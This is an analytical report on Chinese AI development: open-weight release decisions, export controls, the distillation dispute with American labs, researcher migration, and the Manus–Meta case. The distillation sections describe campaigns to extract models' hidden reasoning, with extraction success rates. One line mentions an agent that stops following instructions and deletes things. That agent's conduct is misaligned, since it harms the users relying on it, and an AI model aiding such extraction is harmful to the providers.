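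State encouragement of open models has conditions. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control. That July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quoted policy analysts who warned that regulation might tighten as Chinese models approached the frontier.

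On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some large models and agents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Companies that publish restricted technology as open source would get nearly automatic licences, Xinhua reported, and the controls would not cover technology that is already public.

### Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro

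If these explanations are right, they should also help predict when companies will stop publishing their best models.

| Reason for openness | When a company would be likely to close its best model |
|---|---|
| Too few chips to serve users | When it can get enough chips |
| Late entry | When it catches up with the leaders |
| Distrust abroad | When foreign customers accept its cloud service, or it stops seeking them |
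| Cloud sales | When rival hosts take too much of the business |
| State encouragement | When Beijing restricts open releases |

Two launches in the autumn of 2026 offer a limited test of this question. In one, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on November 16 but kept its weights closed. Stan reported that developers could use it through Alibaba's cloud for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba still plans to publish small and medium-sized Qwen4 models in stages, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

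Alibaba has gone back to its earlier practice of keeping its Max models closed while publishing many smaller ones. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first Max model with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

Moonshot, by contrast, began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next day. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the best closed ones on that index.

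Moonshot's decision counts against the idea that Chinese companies will close their models as soon as they catch up. But the company kept the weights private for the first 12 days, when anyone who wanted to use the model had to go through a service Moonshot controlled. It also charged $10 per million output tokens, more than twice Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max.

Beijing's draft rules don't explain why Moonshot released its model's weights and Alibaba didn't, since both models exceed the rules' size threshold. According to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, the rules would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, among others. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion, and Moonshot's Kimi site puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion class. Companies had to register certain technology transfers from October 16, yet Moonshot published its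 weights less than three weeks later. The rules may still have made a closed release slightly more attractive to Alibaba, because they don't cover selling access through the cloud.

Cloud sales explain the difference better. Alibaba runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, and if it released Qwen4-Max openly, it would have to compete with every other company that hosted the model. Moonshot has no comparable business to protect. But the chip explanation also fits, since Alibaba probably has far more computing power for serving customers, while Moonshot gains more from letting others run its model. Two companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

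A change that follows a policy announcement also wasn't necessarily caused by it. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16, the day after BIS announced its limits on rented chips. A limited preview had already opened on November 11, so it would be wrong to conclude that the American rule led Alibaba to close the model. Similarly, a rise in forks in the weeks after a policy announcement may have other causes.

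Security may become a stronger reason to keep models closed. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights and said this had reduced the model's hacking skills. If open models become much better at hacking despite such precautions, Beijing may become less willing to grant automatic licences.

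Washington has little influence over whether Chinese developers release their models openly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. A better test of whether the controls encourage openness would be to follow many Chinese laboratories over several years and see whether those that obtained more chips published fewer of their best models.

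## The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can partly make up for their shortage of chips by training their models on the answers of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale and without permission. Both sides agree that distillation is a normal technique, but they disagree about whether these companies used it improperly and how much of their progress came from it.

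### Training one model on another's answers

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Suppose three pens cost $2, and the student wrongly answers that 12 pens cost $24. The teacher's solution divides the 12 pens into four groups of three, at $2 per group, for a total of $8. The developer checks this answer and trains the student to predict the teacher's solution one token at a time. After training on thousands of different problems, the student gets better at breaking down new ones.

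The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that a company can also train the student on its own teacher's inner workings, such as the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Outsiders using a closed model usually have only the text it produces.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and described the project in a story that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

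If those examples averaged 2,000 tokens each, training on all of them once would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a millionth of what DeepSeek needed to train V4-Pro. The extra training took so little compute because Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-72B.

Distillation therefore saves some costs much more than others:

| Cost | Does distillation reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Expert-written solutions | Yes, because the teacher writes them |
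| Trial and error | Yes, because the student can copy a method that works instead of finding one through many failed attempts |
| Later stages of training | Partly, because the student needs less practice |
| First stage of training | Only a little, because the student still has to learn language and general knowledge |
| Running the model for users | No, unless the developer uses a smaller student than it otherwise would |
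| Research beyond the teacher's abilities | No |

Reducing trial and error is especially valuable for reasoning, which is among the most expensive abilities to develop, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

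### The American companies' accusations

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It counts exchanges, each consisting of a request to its Claude models and the reply. The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the later ones come from press accounts of a letter to two senators and of a September report.

| Chinese company | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported them |
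|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from April 22 to June 5 | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. The June figure, reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. The September figure, reported by ThePrint, averages about 1.6 million. Either Alibaba's use grew quickly or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

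According to ThePrint, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information, so if the allegation is true, people using a Chinese chatbot may have unknowingly sent private details to an American company.

Anthropic also said DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored topics.

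In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, OpenAI described attempts since early July to extract its models' protected reasoning, which customers don't normally see. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot and logged 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts, according to Downing's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (2026).

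The evidence for who was responsible varies. Anthropic said data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot. According to The Stack's *Stolen valor*, outside researchers have since published work that implicates Moonshot's Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in using hidden reasoning from American models.

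Both American companies compete with the Chinese developers they accused, and Anthropic has long supported chip controls. These interests are a reason to seek independent confirmation, but only the companies that run the models have full records of who used them.

### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

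They based that judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They did not compare models trained with and without answers from American models, which would have been better evidence of how much the companies depend on distillation.

The section on DeepSeek also gets dates wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so it could have used these two American models only for later versions, and only after the period the agencies gave.

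The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation of open models under permissive licences as authorised, so it doesn't belong in a list of malicious activity. These errors make the advisory less reliable about which American model contributed to which Chinese one, but they don't refute its main accusation.

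The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of distilled data. Buying the answers would add little to that total. Ten billion tokens at $30 per million, OpenAI's price in April 2026, would cost $300,000. The larger omission is the American research and computing that made those answers possible.

### The Chinese reply and the law

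China's commerce ministry responded in July, after reports that Washington was considering sanctions. According to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no basis in fact or law and called the American approach "AI hegemony". The ministry pointed out that many American companies distil Chinese models. It also argued Chinese models came out around the same time as leading American ones, though this doesn't rule out distillation from earlier American models.

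The ministry is right that American developers use the same technique, but the terms of use differ. Most large Chinese open-weight models have licences that allow almost any use. With some exceptions, OpenAI forbids using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

Distillation is not itself illegal, AsiaOne reported, and breaking a company's terms is generally a matter of contract. American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against genuine theft, but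 made no concrete commitments.

### How much of China's progress depends on it

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security claimed that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, which both sides could accept.

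Distilled answers could not have replaced most of the text used in the first stage of training, because there were too few of them. At 2,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would contain about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, more than 100 times as many. The conclusion holds even though exchanges with agents can be much longer than 2,000 tokens.

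A small amount of data can still make a big difference later in training, when models learn to reason and use tools. In an OpenAI experiment, student models learned coding and defensive security tasks better from a teacher's exact reasoning than from summaries of it (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). This is good evidence that the hidden reasoning is valuable, but it doesn't show how much of it Chinese companies obtained or how well their models would have done without it.

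More distillation has not reliably meant a better model. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges with Claude to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot made the open-weight model that came closest to the best closed ones. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected, but it suggests that Moonshot's own engineering matters too.

American companies' stronger defences against distillation have reportedly slowed two Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters' sources said the safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which began distilling Google's and Meta's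 models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

These delays support the view that distillation is important to both companies. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said a new design let the model perform as well as models three or four times as large. If so, engineering can partly make up for having fewer answers from American models to learn from.

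The effect of the safeguards will be hard to measure from now on, because the US limits on rented chips took effect on November 19. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either measure could be responsible. Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot may help, since Z.ai has begun using its own data centre with Chinese chips while Moonshot rents its training compute abroad. A slowdown at Moonshot alone would suggest that the chip limits were responsible, and a similar slowdown at both would suggest the distillation safeguards were, though Z.ai also expects the chip rule to delay it somewhat.

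The evidence so far suggests that distillation played a significant role in Chinese models catching up, particularly in reasoning and coding, but does not establish that it was the main reason.

### A partial substitute for chips

Distillation links the contest over compute to the contest over models, because a developer with few chips can let an American company pay for the experiments that produce a good method, then use its own compute to copy the result. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

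But chips and distillation are also complements. Anthropic argues that collecting and using answers on a large scale takes advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Consistent with this, Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, even though it could still learn from other companies' models.

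Anthropic argues that if distillation lets Chinese companies catch up, their progress is weaker evidence that chip controls have failed. That is a fair conclusion, but controls that Chinese developers can partly avoid by buying answers from American models are still less effective than their designers intended.

Releasing a distilled model openly can spread the gains much further. According to the September advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anyone who builds on an open model trained this way benefits from the American model's abilities, including companies in third countries that never had an Anthropic account.

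Anthropic warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A Chinese developer could add its own protections, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, but users with the weights can remove some of them.

### American countermeasures

The White House first set out a government response on April 23, 2026, in a memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and work with them to develop good practices. The administration would also explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare was "underwhelmed" by these commitments.

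The government has been more cautious about penalties. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing DeepSeek would not necessarily stop it from distilling, because existing export controls don't treat a model's answers as restricted goods.

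American companies can block accounts more quickly than the government can write rules, but a distiller can turn to another supplier, as Moonshot reportedly did when it moved to Google and Meta. Blocking is therefore of limited use when only some companies do it. Some of Meta's models also have open weights, so blocking accounts would not stop anyone from distilling them. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* is sceptical that American countermeasures can succeed.

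These defences also affect honest customers. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because distillers often abused these accounts. Students and small companies are therefore likely to face more delays and refusals than large companies with established contracts.

The three security agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation might get worse answers without knowing it. If a service had 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the honest ones, it would alter answers for about 50,000 honest customers, twice the number of fraudulent accounts.

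OpenAI reported that attempts to extract protected reasoning in its own tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a software developer, objects to hiding a model's reasoning because customers pay for it and need to see it when they run agents on complicated tasks. The reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and a customer who can't read it may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something.

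## Where Chinese AI researchers work

A Chinese company that wants American methods can also hire someone who learned them in the United States. Two studies of how often such people go back sampled different groups, so their very different results can both be right. One followed 100 Chinese researchers in the United States and found that 10 had moved to China six years later. The other found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile researchers behind DeepSeek's papers ended up in China.

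### Researchers who were in the United States in 2019

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) started with 675 authors of papers at the 2019 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective AI conferences. Exactly 100 of them were of Chinese origin and worked or studied at US institutions. "Origin" in such studies means the country where someone earned their first degree, which is only a rough guide to nationality.

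By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries. Of those at US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

With a sample of only 100, the true share that moved to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 17%. Broader data also suggest that most stay in the US. In the early 2000s, more than 90% of Chinese nationals with new US doctorates in science and engineering were still in the country five years later. That figure has since fallen to about 83%, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

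Six years may be too short to judge, and some of the 87 may still leave. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, which groups AI researchers by the year of their doctorate, suggests that those who return tend to do so after seven to ten years.

The few who returned to China have also had a large effect there. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 started Moonshot, which develops Kimi.

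### Researchers who worked on DeepSeek's papers

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, in which Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Of the other 126, 80 had been at a US institution at some point, and most of those 80 are now in China.

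Sheehan and Zhuang could not have found people like the 145, because they looked only at researchers who were already in the United States. Johnston and Zegart's data covered people who had worked on DeepSeek papers, so it would probably leave out someone who moved from Tsinghua University to Google and stayed there.

This is why the 70.3% is not a return rate. To calculate a return rate, one divides the number of people who came back by the number who went abroad. DeepSeek's author lists leave out nearly everyone who stayed abroad, as well as returnees who joined other employers. In the two invented cases below, 1,000 Chinese researchers go to the United States, and 80 of them work on DeepSeek's papers at some point:

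| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Went to the United States | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returned to China | 100 | 500 |
| DeepSeek authors now in China | 56 | 56 |
| DeepSeek authors now elsewhere | 24 | 24 |
| Share of these DeepSeek authors in China | 70% | 70% |
| Actual return rate | 10% | 50% |

Looking only at DeepSeek's authors would give 70% in both cases, even though the return rate is five times as high in the second.

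Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has a retention problem, because its institutions train researchers who then leave. Their data can't establish this, since DeepSeek could have hired many returnees even if nearly all the other researchers trained in America had stayed. They also report that how long researchers spent in the United States did not predict whether they returned to China. But only 13 of the DeepSeek authors had spent five years or more there, too few to detect any but a very strong relationship.

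Their other main conclusion, that China now produces leading AI researchers who never pass through the United States, has much better support. It rests on a direct count and would hold whatever the missing data showed. People with purely Chinese careers make up between 41% and 65% of the 356, depending on how many of the 85 authors without known affiliations had been abroad.

Foreign experience was common at DeepSeek, although some accounts describe the company as entirely home-grown. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, Johnston and Zegart could confirm a purely Chinese career for only ten. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* attributes DeepSeek's early 2025 success to "a team entirely educated in China", and The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) found that none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. This may be true of R1's core team,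 since researchers can have a foreign affiliation through a job or a visit without holding a foreign degree.

### The origins and workplaces of NeurIPS authors

Neither study shows how the whole field is changing. The think tank MacroPolo surveyed NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2022 but closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued its series in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2026.

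| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Work or study in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work or study in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Authors of Chinese origin who are in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang. The 47% for 2022 comes from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), and the rest come from Ma and Yang. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share of workplaces at 42% instead of 46%, so how far it has fallen since then is uncertain.

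The share of authors who work in China rose by about 14 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Growth in the number of Chinese-origin authors would have raised it by about 6 points even if the proportion of them working in China had stayed at 57%. Most of the rest came from a rise in that proportion. The increase therefore came about equally from China educating more of the field and from keeping more of the people it educates.

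Very little of it came from foreigners. Nearly all of the 41% who work in China also took their first degree there (57% × 69% = 39%). China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States, only one person had moved the other way. That ratio, which was 46 to one in 2022, compares where people work now with where they took their first degrees, rather than counting moves in a single year.

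The United States remains much better at attracting people from abroad. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had first degrees from Chinese universities. Ma and Yang found that this share rose by another 4 points between 2022 and 2025. So American AI research relies more on people educated in China, even though a smaller share of them work in America.

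The three surveys used different methods. MacroPolo took random samples of 675 authors in 2019 and 867 in 2022, with a margin of error of about 7 points, according to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 authors using the career histories researchers enter on OpenReview, the conference's submission site, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). The larger sample makes chance errors much smaller, but relying on these histories could overstate China's share if Chinese authors fill them in more completely than others do.

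The Economist went back to random sampling and found that, of almost 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference, 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. China's lead therefore doesn't depend on the change in method, though it may be a little smaller than Ma and Yang estimate.

NeurIPS is also becoming a less reliable guide to where the best researchers work. The Economist pointed out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while more of America's best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. A professor who leaves Stanford for one of these laboratories may drop out of the American count while still working in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by following the same people whether or not they kept publishing.

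The same problem affects the best evidence that returns are becoming more common. In 2019, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China, and by 2025, 28% were. Unlike the DeepSeek figure, this one includes people who stayed abroad, but only if they still publish at NeurIPS. It is therefore probably too high if those who stayed in America were more likely to stop publishing there. It also covers people who studied in Britain, Singapore or elsewhere outside China. Returns have probably risen, but by less than these percentages suggest.

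### How returning scientists affect their colleagues

Returnees may also improve other people's research. In a 2026 working paper summarised by the Stanford center, Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and two colleagues studied more than 600,000 papers published from 2003 to 2022 in elite journals of chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science. They identified ethnically Chinese scientists from their names and counted them as returnees when their affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The number of returnees grew from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022.

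Ru and colleagues used citations to measure the quality of each scientist's research. When scientists in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, their score rose by about 8% that year and was about 15% higher three years later. These scientists had all worked with co-authors abroad before, so the gain probably did not come only from international collaboration. But returnees may have chosen partners whose work was already improving.

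Scientists who had never worked with a returnee also seemed to gain. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with a 17% rise in their scores. That is surprisingly large for one hire, and larger than the gain for direct collaborators. Some of the rise may come from universities recruiting returnees and buying better equipment at the same time. The analysis controlled for each institution's existing strength, but that would not remove the effect of new spending.

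The study did not cover AI. It found gains mostly in chemistry and physics, with little or no comparable effect in the life sciences, and AI might resemble either group. AI researchers also do much of their most valuable work inside companies that don't publish it. A returnee could therefore be more useful to a new employer, because colleagues could not have learned the same things from papers. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gave the ability to recognise useful research questions as an example of such knowledge.

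### Why researchers move

There is better evidence that researchers move for jobs, or because of obstacles in the United States, than that they move for compute. Places with plenty of compute should attract them, though, if people and chips are complements.

Recent returnees told The Economist that a strong job market, interesting work and being near family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition at Chinese companies. Lee also mentioned China's larger research budgets and the barriers to promotion that many Asians face in the United States. Another reason is suspicion from the US government. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that it had racially profiled them. These accounts are good evidence of what researchers care about, but they don't show how many would have stayed abroad if one of these reasons hadn't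 applied.

Pay alone can't explain why researchers return to China, because Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as large Chinese technology companies. The gap may be narrowing, though. Ma cited pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as one of China's attractions, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The Chinese government's Qiming Plan offers some recruits salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Such offers could persuade someone who already has other reasons to go back.

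Visas probably matter more for people who have not yet reached the United States than for those who have settled there. This would explain why most of the 2019 group stayed in the United States while a growing share of Chinese graduates never left China. Ma and Yang think tighter visa rules and China's booming AI industry are the likely reasons more researchers stay in China, but both changed over the same years and they did not test them separately. Comparing similar students who did and did not get American visas would better test the effect of visas.

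American universities can also turn students away. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Any who then went to a Chinese university would appear in the statistics as researchers China had retained, even though they had wanted to leave.

None of these studies reports researchers moving to get better access to chips, and Sheehan and Zhuang mention chips only as one of America's advantages. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose sharply in the three years after Washington restricted chip sales, whereas researchers leaving for better access to chips would have tended to lower it. That doesn't rule out an effect, since the share might have risen even faster without the controls. A fairer test would check whether Chinese employers that lost access to advanced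 chips also lost more researchers than those that kept it.

### Whether skilled people can make up for scarce chips

Good engineers can get more out of the chips they have, as the Shenzhen team did when it nearly tripled the training speed of Huawei's chips. But tuning can't push a chip past its theoretical maximum, and DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests that skill can't yet solve every hardware problem.

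It is harder to tell whether skill can close the gap with American companies, since they also have excellent engineers, many of them from China. According to The Economist, a leaked staff list for Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half of its researchers as Chinese. To close the gap through skill, Chinese teams would have to be better than American teams at saving compute, or have more people working on ways to save it.

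The data company Digital Science counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and Europe combined, though 47% of those in China are students. In Ding's theory, a large workforce matters most, but it may do less to offset a shortage of chips for training the largest models, because small, specialised teams do that work.

Citations are inconclusive evidence of how good those teams are. The median DeepSeek author had 681 citations in 2026, up from 249 a year earlier, but Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the rise to the attention DeepSeek's own papers received. None of these studies compared teams of different ability using the same hardware, which researchers would need to do.

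The Hoover study argues that the United States can't close its talent gap with China through visa restrictions or export controls alone (reported in Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*). The two policies may work against each other. Chip controls make engineers who can save compute more valuable to Chinese companies, while visa restrictions leave more of those engineers in China for the companies to hire.

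## Manus and government limits on movement

In April 2026, Beijing ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Officials had reportedly kept two of the founders in China while reviewing the company's sale to Meta. Washington also limits researchers' movement, but mostly by restricting who can enter the United States and what they can work on.

### From Beijing to Singapore and back

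Manus is an AI agent that works towards a user's goal on a virtual computer in the cloud, using a browser, a code editor and other tools. According to 霍 (2026), in *大厂夹缝中的Manus*, its developer, Butterfly Effect, trains no foundation model and initially used Anthropic's Claude. The company's expertise is therefore mostly in the software that directs other companies' models.

The business behind Manus started with a Beijing company in April 2022 and added a Singapore company around 2023, according to *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. Manus launched in March 2025, and the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark soon led a $75 million investment. That summer, the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore.

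American rules may have encouraged Manus's move to Singapore. They bar much American investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's stake. Gordon (2026) pointed out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that a Singaporean company could also get Nvidia's chips more easily.

On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2–3 billion. Meta said that Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would stop operating in China, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The acquisition closed that December, although some later reports call it "proposed". By April, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors such as Tencent had received their money.

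China's commerce ministry said on January 8 that it would investigate. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials then told them they could travel within China but not leave it, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (Kaur, 2026). The Wall Street Journal described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The difference may have mattered little to the two men in practice, because the NDRC was investigating their company.

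On April 27, the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. In June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems, and the founders were looking for about $1 billion to help buy the company back, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026). Earlier shareholders bought it at the price Meta had paid, 霍 reported. Manus told users it would delete some of their data on August 24 as part of the separation (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*), and it announced on September 1 that it was independent again.

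Manus now has more Chinese money behind it and is hiring in Beijing. On October 8 it announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta had paid (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). Tencent had reportedly taken over Benchmark's shares and become the largest outside investor. All 17 jobs Manus advertised that day were in Beijing, and it was preparing a version for the Chinese market (凤凰网, 2026, *一天收到上千份简历，融资5亿美元，Manus北京大举招人*). That version will probably need a Chinese model, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

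Xiao registered another Beijing software company on November 30, with capital of 1,000 yuan (about $150), according to 东方财富网's *Manus创始人在北京成立蝴蝶新生科技公司* (2026). An unnamed source in AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) said Manus won't start the process of listing in Hong Kong until at least 2027. As of early December, Beijing had not said publicly whether Xiao and Ji could leave the country.

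The higher valuation shows that the order did not ruin the company. But Manus's annualised revenue grew from about $100 million to about $500 million while Meta owned it, so it's too early to know how well the company will do on its own.

### When a team's know-how counts as Chinese

Meta, an American company, bought Manus, a Singaporean one. Chinese officials could undo the sale under China's foreign investment rules only by treating Manus as a business in China. The security review measures, in force since 2021, cover both direct and indirect investment in sectors such as key technologies and internet services if the foreign investor gains control. An investor with less than half the shares can have control through its influence over staff, finances or technology, according to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026).

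The NDRC did not explain how it applied these rules, but *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* plausibly suggests that officials may have reasoned that the same product and team had continued under a new legal owner. Engineers at the Beijing company built the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025. The order also refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than of shares in a particular company.

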